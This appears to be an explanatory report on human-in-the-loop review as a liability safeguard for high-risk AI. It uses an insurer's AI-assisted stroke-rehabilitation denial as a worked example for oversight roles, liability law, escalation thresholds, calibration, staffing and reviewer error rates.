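# Human-in-the-loop design as a liability safeguard for high-risk AI products and services

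## What a human in the loop is and what it is expected to do

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an AI system takes effect. Hospitals, banks, insurers and armies use humans in the loop, and lawmakers increasingly require them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions; and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections help to train the model. Companies that sell or use AI for risky decisions often also hope that having a person in the loop will limit what the company has to pay when a decision turns out badly.

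In American health insurance, for example, many treatments need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree, before treatment starts, to pay for it. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, AI systems help insurers sort requests and decide on coverage, often without any human involvement, though many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that depend on clinical questions. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, insurers issue millions of full or partial denials a year (Undark, 2026).

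Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke. Software the insurer bought from another company compares the patient with earlier patients and recommends refusal. An employee opens the case, sees the recommendation and a short summary, and clicks "approve", which approves the refusal. The insurer then sends the refusal letter.

The insurer wants this employee to catch the software's errors and to reduce liability. If the patient sues, the insurer can say that a trained person looked at the case, and the software company can say that its product only gave advice. Either benefit can come without the other. An employee who reads every file and reverses a third of the mistaken refusals helps those patients, but the insurer still has to answer for the other two thirds, and its records now show that someone examined each of them and missed the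 mistake. An employee who clicks through the same files in a few seconds each changes no outcomes and may still be blamed.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain why companies might settle for the second kind of employee. As long as liability falls on whoever was involved at the last moment, designers have a reason to put a person there, even one with no effective means of changing the decision. They cite the US road safety regulator's finding that Tesla's Autopilot software gave up control less than one second before the first impact in sixteen crashes. They suspect that the purpose may have been to shift blame to the driver. The finding does not prove that motive, but a driver cannot do anything useful in less than a second. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the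 EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

### In, on and over the loop

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. These terms come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In the stroke case, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. An insurer that built its own software would be both. The reviewer is anyone who checks, approves, changes or stops an output, such as a nurse, a claims clerk or a loan officer. High-risk AI here means AI whose errors can seriously harm health, safety, livelihood or rights. The AI Act also has a legal class of that name, with its own definition.

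People can oversee an AI system in different roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate, because the process yields no decision until that person acts. They compare the human on the loop to a switch, because the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its overall performance, without intervening in single decisions. Hospitals often have people in more than one of these roles. In an illustration from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist changes one report that the AI tool has written, while a governance committee, working over the loop, limits the tool to certain patient groups. EU guidance from 2019 includes a role similar to the human over the loop, "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes as keeping people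 as the ultimate authority over the system.

Now suppose the insurer changes one setting, so that a refusal letter goes out automatically if the reviewer hasn't acted on the recommendation within four hours. The screen looks the same, and the insurer still promises in its policy that a person reviews every denial. But when the reviewer is off sick, refusals that would once have waited in a queue now go out to patients without review. The system now has a human on the loop, although the insurer still describes it as having a human in the loop.

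Baum and Laux draw the dividing line between a required approval and a limited time to veto. A widely used scale of automation lists the two as neighbouring levels, five and six, which suggests that the machine has only slightly more authority at six. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, and the earlier example of the sick reviewer supports their view. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it suggests a level of safety that current AI decision systems do not justify.

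Asking what happens when nobody acts shows whether a reviewer is in the loop or on it, but not how well the reviewer does the job. Baum and Laux count a required sign-off as a gate "however routine", so an employee who rubber-stamps every refusal, approving it without a real examination, is still in the loop. A watchful person on the loop may well stop more bad refusals. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop more broadly, as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, including people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the laws they survey so often put people into a process without making sure that they can do the job. The wording may soon matter more. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current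 default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

### What the reviewer is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and one employee may hold several at once.

The most obvious role of a human in the loop is to correct outputs that are plainly wrong, that suit most people but not the person concerned, or that reproduce a social bias. For example, a risk calculator may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's MIDAS system accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Even when a human reviewer took part,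 44 percent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure how much reviewers helped.

A human in a resilience role acts when the system breaks down. For example, a claims employee might notice that the software has refused every stroke patient since Tuesday's update and stop the software.

Two of the reviewer's roles serve the person affected by the decision, and a reviewer can fill both without reducing the error rate. A reviewer may justify the decision by giving reasons that the patient can accept or contest. A reviewer may also protect dignity, on the view that letting a machine alone decide something important about a person treats that person as an object.

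The reviewer is also expected to be accountable for the final decision. This is fair if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without those, the reviewer is what the researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a closely related idea.

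The remaining roles are more modest. A stand-in is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. A person in a friction role slows down a fast system, as would happen if every stock trade needed a human signature. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. A person in an interface role links the system to its users, like a clerk who types in a customer's details and reads out the result.

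Each role has different requirements. A reviewer who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is meant to justify decisions must understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need to be able to change them. A liability sponge only needs to be present. Problems arise when a company says the reviewer has one role but equips them for another. Polish job centres did something like this between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but in practice they were closer to stand-ins. EDPS reports that they had too many cases and too little training, and that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides.

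### The MABA-MABA trap

MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at". It goes back to a list that Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, which listed machines as better at repetitive routine and humans as better at improvising. Crootof and colleagues accept that such lists contain some truth, but they call it a trap to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both.

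Pairing a person with a machine may combine their weaknesses as easily as their strengths. A slow person delays a fast machine, a prejudiced one makes its decisions less consistent, and the machine's speed leaves no time for the careful judgment the person was there to provide. The pairing also creates new work. An employee who used to decide claims now watches software decide them. People are poor at sustained watching, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them worse at it.

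Crootof and colleagues describe the August 2017 collision between the USS *John McCain*, an American destroyer, and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed it. The ship turned unexpectedly and seemed not to respond to the helm. The added human control had made the ship harder to steer. The Navy found the captain at fault, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

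People and machines sometimes do better together. For a time, teams of human and computer chess players beat either kind of player alone. But this benefit should not be assumed, because only a test of the whole system, including the person, can show it. EDPS adds a risk that such a test could miss: an organisation that trusts its reviewers to catch mistakes may test its software less and delay fixing it. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The product's backers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

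### The routes to liability

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm or a breach, usually by paying money. The insurer, the software company or the employee could be held liable for the refused rehabilitation on several legal grounds. The details differ between countries and, in the United States, between states.

A company can often breach a regulation without injuring anyone. If the rules require a clinician to review each denial and no clinician did, the regulator can fine the insurer or order it to stop. Some laws also let affected people sue. Human review can also keep a system outside the stricter rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a health professional can escape US regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Crootof and colleagues point out that the developer need only intend such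 a review, and the software does not have to wait for one.

To prove negligence, the injured person (the claimant) must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken, and so caused a loss. Courts compare a doctor or nurse with a competent member of the profession. More than one party can be negligent over the same refusal: the employee for approving it without reading, the insurer for assigning four hundred files a day, and the software company for releasing a tool it had barely tested. Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If a careful reviewer with the same summary would also have approved the refusal, the employee's carelessness did not cause the loss.

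Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An insurer therefore usually cannot avoid liability by blaming the employee who reviewed a decision, because the employee's mistake is a reason the insurer must pay. The provider is better placed because the reviewer works for someone else. The rule does not generally extend to independent contractors, so liability can depend on who employs the reviewer and on what terms.

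Under strict product liability, those who make or sell a defective product are liable when it injures someone, however careful they were. The claimant has to prove a defect, not carelessness. The defect may be in how a particular unit was built, in the instructions and warnings, or in the design. To prove a design defect in many American states, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design, which makes the argument similar to one about negligence. Strict liability mostly covers bodily injury and property damage, not purely financial loss, and jurisdictions differ on whether software is a product. A maker will tend to argue that the human reviewer caused the harm. The claimant can reply that a design is defective if it depends on a tired person noticing a rare mistake.

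Contract liability comes from breaking a promise. The patient's policy is a promise to pay for covered treatment, and an insurer that wrongly refuses has broken it, no matter who or what made the decision or how carefully. The insurer's separate contract with the software company may make the insurer responsible for checking every output, cap the damages either side can claim, or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. These terms affect how the two companies share losses, but they do not normally bind a patient who never agreed to them.

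When several parties share the blame, many legal systems apply comparative fault, a rule that divides damages according to each party's share of the fault. If the patient's loss is $1 million and a jury puts 20 percent of the fault on the provider and 80 percent on the insurer, the provider owes $200,000. (Some places let the patient collect the whole sum from one defendant, who must then seek the other's share.) Any carelessness by the patient reduces the award. The insurer's reviewer can save the provider money even without clearing it of fault, because each percentage point that moves from the software to the reviewer takes $10,000 off the provider's share. The insurer gains nothing when blame shifts from its management to the reviewer, because it pays for its employee's share anyway.

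## Where the person is placed and which cases reach them

The request for stroke rehabilitation goes through several stages: the file arrives, the software scores it, a person or system decides, a letter goes out, and the patient either starts treatment or goes home without it. The insurer can put a reviewer at any of these stages. The placement determines what the reviewer sees, what they can still change, and often whether they can act in time to help.

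### Seven places along one decision

| Place | What the reviewer receives | What they can change | Time left before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment before seeing the AI output | The file alone | Their own conclusion, for comparison with the AI's | As long as the patient can wait |
| Approval before action | The AI output, usually with a summary | This decision, or only whether it goes ahead | As long as the queue allows |
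| Second reading | The file, sometimes with the first reader's or the AI's finding | The joint result | Usually hours or days |
| Escalated cases | Only the cases that a rule has picked out | This decision | Days for a claim, seconds for a car |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | A stream of actions or a dashboard | Whether the system carries on | Minutes, seconds or less |
| Sampling after the fact | A few finished decisions | Future decisions, and sometimes a remedy for this one | Often none for the sampled case |
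| Appeal by the person affected | The objection and any new evidence | This decision, after it has taken effect | Often none |

If a nurse records a decision before opening the AI's recommendation, the recommendation cannot sway that decision. In the breast-screening study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a scan above a set AI risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This placement saves no reading time, because people still do the whole job. It can also fail when the two judgments differ, because a nurse who has to write a page of reasons for every disagreement and none for agreeing will soon start deferring to the AI.

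Requiring a person's approval before each action tends to fail because people start approving out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue". Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent, according to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check,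 so it had an interest in the result.

Users of the same tool reject 39 percent of its plans, which describe the work before it starts. People may have more to object to in a plan than in a single command, but the difference in rejection rates suggests that asking a reviewer one question at the right moment can prompt closer review than asking many small ones.

A second reading helps only as far as the two readers make different mistakes. If the second reader sees the first one's conclusion, or both start from the same AI score, they are likely to miss the same cases. Each may also count on the other to catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* documents the oversight of a hiring system and reports a risk that neither of two officially designated overseers would take full responsibility.

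With escalation, the software handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person. *AI and Human Oversight* gives the example of a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags those with coding discrepancies or doubts about seriousness or cause. An error that the system doesn't flag never reaches the reviewer. Flagged cases can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delays that added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" and saw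 no sign of a software fault in the cars, Fortune (2025) reported. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do when every request is treated as a separate case.

Live monitoring leaves a person the least time to act. In the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, the system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. In slower work, monitoring can suit people better than approving every action. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, reposted by CFA UK, found that new users let the tool run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human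 in the loop illusion*. These figures don't show how many interruptions came in time.

Sampling after the fact comes too late for most of the people affected, and it can miss a defect for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of an organisation's twenty controls each year and spots a defect in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of finding a given defect in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three years.

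An appeal brings in the patient, who knows their own circumstances best. But the patient has to understand the refusal and have the strength to fight it, which is hard for someone recovering from a stroke. The weeks in which rehabilitation would have helped most may pass in the meantime. Appeals also correct only mistaken refusals, because nobody appeals against a mistaken approval.

### How much the person contributes

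Two insurers may both place an employee at the last step before a decision letter goes out, but one employee can rewrite the decision while the other can only delay it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies set-ups by the questions the person answers for the system and by whether those answers can change the result.

In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. Mathematicians study what the program can compute with the oracle's help and ignore how the oracle finds its answers. Chiodo and colleagues borrow this idea and put the human in the oracle's place, without assuming that the human is right. They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, so a comment box whose contents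 the software stores but never uses does not count.

In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the person can only let the system finish or stop it. In an endpoint action there is one query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction there are multiple queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and the system continues computing between answers. A route planner could work in any of these ways. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops.

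These categories do not correspond to the distinction between being in the loop and on it. Suppose the insurer's employee can release or block a refusal but cannot turn it into an approval. Baum and Laux would call that employee a human in the loop, since no letter goes out without them, while Chiodo and colleagues would call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If the employee could also change the refusal into an approval, they would be performing an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might ask whether the patient could walk before the stroke and whether anyone is at home to help, and choose its next question based on the answers, before recommending anything.

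Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most influence. Their case is theoretical, and they did not measure whether such reviewers catch more errors. They also warn that long exchanges tire people and that many small answers may barely change the output. The mathematics also omits human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle become a single choice from a list of about a million combinations, which no reviewer could use.

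Involved interaction leaves a record of the questions and answers that went into the decision, so the insurer can explain the refusal more fully. But if two nurses gave fifteen answers and the software did its own calculations between answers, it is hard to say whose contribution led to the refusal, which matters for liability. With an endpoint action, everyone knows which employee clicked, but the reasoning before the click may remain opaque.

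Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, which may be too strong. If the software always gives the same output for the same inputs, the insurer can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the refusal stands. That works less well when later questions depend on earlier answers. Clear attribution in an endpoint action can also mislead, because knowing who clicked does not show that the person could have known better.

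### Whether the person can do the job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets out conditions for human oversight that apply at any of these places. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer gathers evidence until there is enough to step in. For monitoring to work, the right information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to work, the reviewer must be capable of acting and have a feasible action to take.

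Suppose the stroke patient's case depends on a physiotherapist's note that she is improving quickly. If the summary omits the note, the employee does not have the information. If the note is in small type among forty other lines, the employee may not notice it. An employee who reads it without knowing that fast early improvement is a reason for intensive therapy will misinterpret it. An employee who understands the note still cannot act on it if only a supervisor is allowed to reverse a refusal. Even with that authority, the employee may not have time, because each reversal takes forty minutes of paperwork and hundreds more files are waiting. Any one of these failures is enough for the refusal to go out.

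The purpose of oversight determines how demanding the conditions are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes handover, where a person takes over a case that the system cannot manage, from error detection, where the person must spot a bad output that may look like all the others. The most ambitious aim is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Someone reviewing one file at a time cannot detect some faults. If the software refuses patients from one hospital twice as often as similar patients elsewhere, each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and only someone who studies the totals will see the pattern. The framework therefore adds systemic oversight, usually by developers, and compliance oversight to enforce regulations and contracts.

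### Deciding which cases to review

A company that cannot afford to review every case needs an escalation threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a case goes to a reviewer. It can calculate the threshold from four quantities: the probability p that the AI is wrong in a given case, the cost L of an error, the cost r of a review, and the catch rate c, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects.

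Without review, the expected cost of the case is p × L. With review, the company pays r and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is r + p × (1 − c) × L. Review is cheaper when

p × c × L > r

or, put as a threshold, when p is greater than r ÷ (c × L).

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $5,000, a review costs $8 and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors. The insurer should send a case to a reviewer if the chance of error is more than 8 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000), which is about 0.27 percent, or one in 375. A review saves $30 on average when the chance of error is 1 percent, but only $3, less than the review costs, when the chance is 0.1 percent.

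The formula ignores wrong overrides, the correct outputs that a reviewer changes into errors, so it overstates the value of review when reviewers make many of them. The threshold also depends on the catch rate. If the insurer's employees caught only 13.6 percent of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold would rise to about 1.2 percent. It would then make sense to send them fewer cases or fix whatever stops them from catching more errors.

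Such rules originate in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify an item. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an item when the probability of its best answer falls below a fixed level. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. If the reviewer catches every error, the insurer's threshold reduces to r ÷ L, which is Chow's rule expressed in costs.

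Different kinds of error often call for different review thresholds. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested escalation rules on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should then go to review if its chance of error is above 1 percent, and a prediction of "too warm" only if its chance of error is above 33 percent. An insurer weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful payments would probably also arrive at two quite different thresholds.

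The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count as the cost of an error. If only one in ten wrongly refused patients ever obtains the $5,000, the insurer may estimate its own average cost per error at $500. Its threshold then rises tenfold, to 2.7 percent, while the other nine patients bear their own losses. Liability can therefore change which cases get reviewed, because a company that expects to pay for more of the harm will choose a lower threshold.

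Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. In their model, the right place for an approval gate depends on the ratio of expected harm to review cost and on how quickly errors spread. A person reviews every action whose expected harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it. They acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, and they note that the law may require a person for some decisions regardless of the model's result.

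### When the confidence score is wrong

The formula requires the true probability of error, but the insurer has only the software's estimate. In a well-calibrated system, estimates match actual error rates. For example, about 1 percent of the outputs it rates at a 1 percent risk are wrong. Suppose the software gives 1,000 refusals a risk of 0.1 percent each, but 2 percent of them are wrong. None would be reviewed, because the estimates fall below the threshold. Reviewing them would have cost $8,000 and caught about 12 of the 20 errors, saving $60,000. If the software instead overestimated the risk, it would send reviewers too many sound decisions.

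*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Yu and colleagues found something similar by experiment. For their main model, which was well calibrated, Chow's rule had the lowest loss of the policies they tried, at 0.416 review-units a day. For a model they had deliberately made overconfident, its loss was 1.478, compared with 0.566 for a rule that first learned from past errors how far to trust the model.

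Cases unlike anything in the training data are especially dangerous because the software may give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates these novel cases from ambiguous ones, in which similar patients in the past had different outcomes. A good confidence score will reflect that ambiguity. A separate filter can catch some novel cases by measuring how far each case lies from the training data.

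When Yu and colleagues moved their model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days, yet Chow's rule sent only 8 to 36 percent of days to review. Their filter for unfamiliar data flagged every day at all ten stations, which was safe but meant reviewing everything. An insurer that uses software in one state after training it on patients in another could face the same choice between trusting an unreliable score and finding many more reviewers.

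A threshold as low as 0.27 percent is also hard to verify. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model's 427 most confident answers contained no errors, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7 percent, well above the insurer's threshold. The insurer would need thousands of cases with known correct answers to tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

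### Staffing, and the cases nobody reviews

If the insurer makes 10,000 decisions a week and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. If it escalates 8 percent of them to reviewers, the 800 cases take 80 hours, which two people can do.

Two reviewers can handle the expected cases but have no spare time. One sick day leaves 80 cases waiting, and a software update that doubled escalations would create a backlog of 800 after a week. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) argues that when capacity is limited, the downside of escalating a case changes over time, because each new case delays those behind it. An insurer could raise its escalation threshold whenever the queue is long, but a patient's chance of a review would then depend partly on how busy the week was.

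The 8 percent is set by a budget and may have little to do with the threshold that the costs justify. If 2 percent of the software's decisions are wrong, there are 200 errors a week. Reviewing every decision would cost $80,000 and catch 120 of them, saving $600,000. On the insurer's own figures, employing two reviewers instead of 25 costs more than it saves, and a patient's lawyer could make the same calculation. Yu and colleagues show that when a budget is fixed, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving. Each additional review then saves less than the one before.

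The other 92 percent, 9,200 decisions a week, depend on the software being right when it is confident. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* reports on a model that got 7.3 percent of 1,218 answers wrong overall, and 2.6 percent wrong among the 80 percent in which it was most confident. Most of the errors were in the remaining fifth. If the insurer's software had the same 2.6 percent error rate, its unreviewed decisions would include about 235 errors a week.

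Breast screening offers the best evidence that this kind of routing can work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, which cut the reading workload by 44 percent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent went to one radiologist. The trial's final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Routing did not make screening worse as measured by interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that they occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading.

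But in Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that only about 45 percent of interval cancers had received the top risk score, which triggered double reading in MASAI. A radiologist still read every low-risk scan in MASAI, whereas nobody reads the insurer's 9,200 cases.

The Swedish researchers could also count the cancers that screening missed, because those women were later diagnosed. When a patient accepts a wrongful refusal, no later record shows the error. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes this as selective feedback, meaning that the system learns the right answer only for cases a person has reviewed. An insurer that checks only escalated cases can have an excellent record on the 8 percent and know almost nothing about the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, therefore evaluates the software and the human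 review path as one system.

To learn about the unreviewed decisions, the insurer has to review some of them at random. Suppose a fault causes wrongful refusals in 0.5 percent of the 9,200, or 46 patients a week, and an auditor who checks 100 random files recognises 60 percent of the errors. The auditor has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of these refusals in a given week. Finding the first would take nearly four weeks on average, by which time about 180 patients would have been wrongly refused.

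## How much a reviewer changes the error rate

A reviewer who receives a refusal may correct a mistake, miss it or make a new one. The number of errors left after review depends on the AI's own error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and the wrong-override rate (f), which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes into errors.

Suppose the insurer's software recommends 1,000 refusals and 5 percent of them are wrong. The reviewer receives 50 wrong refusals and 950 correct ones. With a catch rate of 80 percent, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 and misses 10. With a wrong-override rate of 2 percent, the reviewer also turns 19 of the 950 correct refusals into mistaken approvals. That leaves 29 errors, or 2.9 percent. In symbols, the error rate after review is

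e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part of the formula counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second part counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of the errors, 30 remain and the reviewer still adds 19 new ones, so 4.9 percent of the decisions are wrong, compared with 5 percent without review. At $8 a review, the insurer has spent $8,000 to reduce the number of errors by one.

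Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. With the figures above, the reviewer breaks even at a catch rate of 38 percent. Suppose an update cuts the software's error rate to 1 percent and the reviewer works as before. There are now only 10 errors to catch, and the reviewer wrongly reverses about 20 of the 990 correct refusals. Even if the reviewer caught all 10 errors, the final error rate would be almost 2 percent, about twice the software's rate without review.

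| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 50 | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 10 | 22 |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.5% | 10 | 7 |

A real reviewer who sees fewer errors may start to trust the software and override it less, which would lower the wrong-override rate but probably the catch rate too. Whether or not the reviewer's behavior changes, an insurer can't assume that a reviewer who reduced errors with last year's software will still reduce them with this year's.

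### When some errors cost more than others

The formula gives mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals equal weight. But a stroke patient who is wrongly refused rehabilitation may never walk properly again, while a mistaken approval only costs the insurer some money. Review can therefore be worth paying for even when it increases the total number of errors.

The software that is wrong 1 percent of the time makes 10 wrongful refusals in every 1,000, which cost $50,000 at the earlier figure of $5,000 each. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them leaves two, which cost $10,000. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct refusals, that adds about 20 mistaken approvals. At an assumed $1,000 each, these cost $19,800. The reviews cost another $8,000, at the earlier figure of $8 each. Review therefore more than doubles the number of errors but lowers the total cost from $50,000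 to $37,800.

More generally, review pays if

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × M + r

where L and r are the costs of an error and a review, as before, and M is the cost of a wrong override. In this example, review stops paying once a mistaken approval costs more than about $1,600. If it cost $5,000, as much as a wrongful refusal, review would raise the total from $50,000 to about $117,000. This could easily happen in medicine, where a doctor who overrules a correct "no cancer" result may send a healthy patient for surgery.

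These figures include the patient's whole loss. If the insurer bore only a tenth of that loss, review would save the insurer $4,000 and cost it $27,800. The insurer would then have a financial reason to drop the reviewer, even though the review benefits patients and the insurer combined.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate

An insurer could test its reviewers by giving them old files without the software's recommendation. Suppose they decide 90 percent of the files correctly. That figure equals the catch rate only if the reviewers do just as well on the files that the software gets wrong and seeing the software's answer doesn't affect their decisions.

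People and machines often find the same cases hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are hard, and the software makes 50 errors, 40 of them in the hard files. A reviewer who correctly decides 95 percent of the easy files and 45 percent of the hard ones is 90 percent accurate overall, but would catch only about 28 of the software's 50 errors, or 55 percent.

Radiologists and AI show this overlap when they look for broken ribs. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with pairs of radiologists on scans of 243 patients in Beijing. The radiologists found 59 percent of the fractures in the seventh to ninth ribs but only 39 percent in the top three. The AI found more in both groups, 78 and 60 percent, but also did worse on the top three. The overlap was only partial, since the AI found 85 percent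 of fresh fractures with little or no displacement, compared with 47 percent for the radiologists.

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital published an experiment in 2023 that makes it possible to separate the effect of hard cases from the effect of seeing the AI's answer. Forty clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI was right about 91 percent of the time and the clinicians by themselves 87 percent. On the scans that the AI got wrong, the unaided clinicians were right only 77 percent of the time, so those scans were harder for people too. When the clinicians could see the AI's wrong answer, they were right 67 percent of the time. This catch rate was 20 points below their overall unaided accuracy, and about half of that gap came from the AI's influence.

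The clinicians rarely changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Their wrong-override rate was about 0.7 percent, so the formula gives an error rate of 3.6 percent after review, which matches the experiment's result. Together, the clinicians and the AI did better than either did alone. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them which confidence scores to distrust. The clinicians also only had to judge one ligament, and they got plenty of practice at disagreeing with the AI because it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

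### Automation bias

*Michael is better than Mehmet* uses a definition of automation bias from earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, where they follow a machine's bad advice. An insurance employee makes an omission error by not looking for a physiotherapist's note that the software left out of its summary. The employee makes a commission error by reading the note, seeing that it supports treatment, and approving the refusal anyway because the software recommended it.

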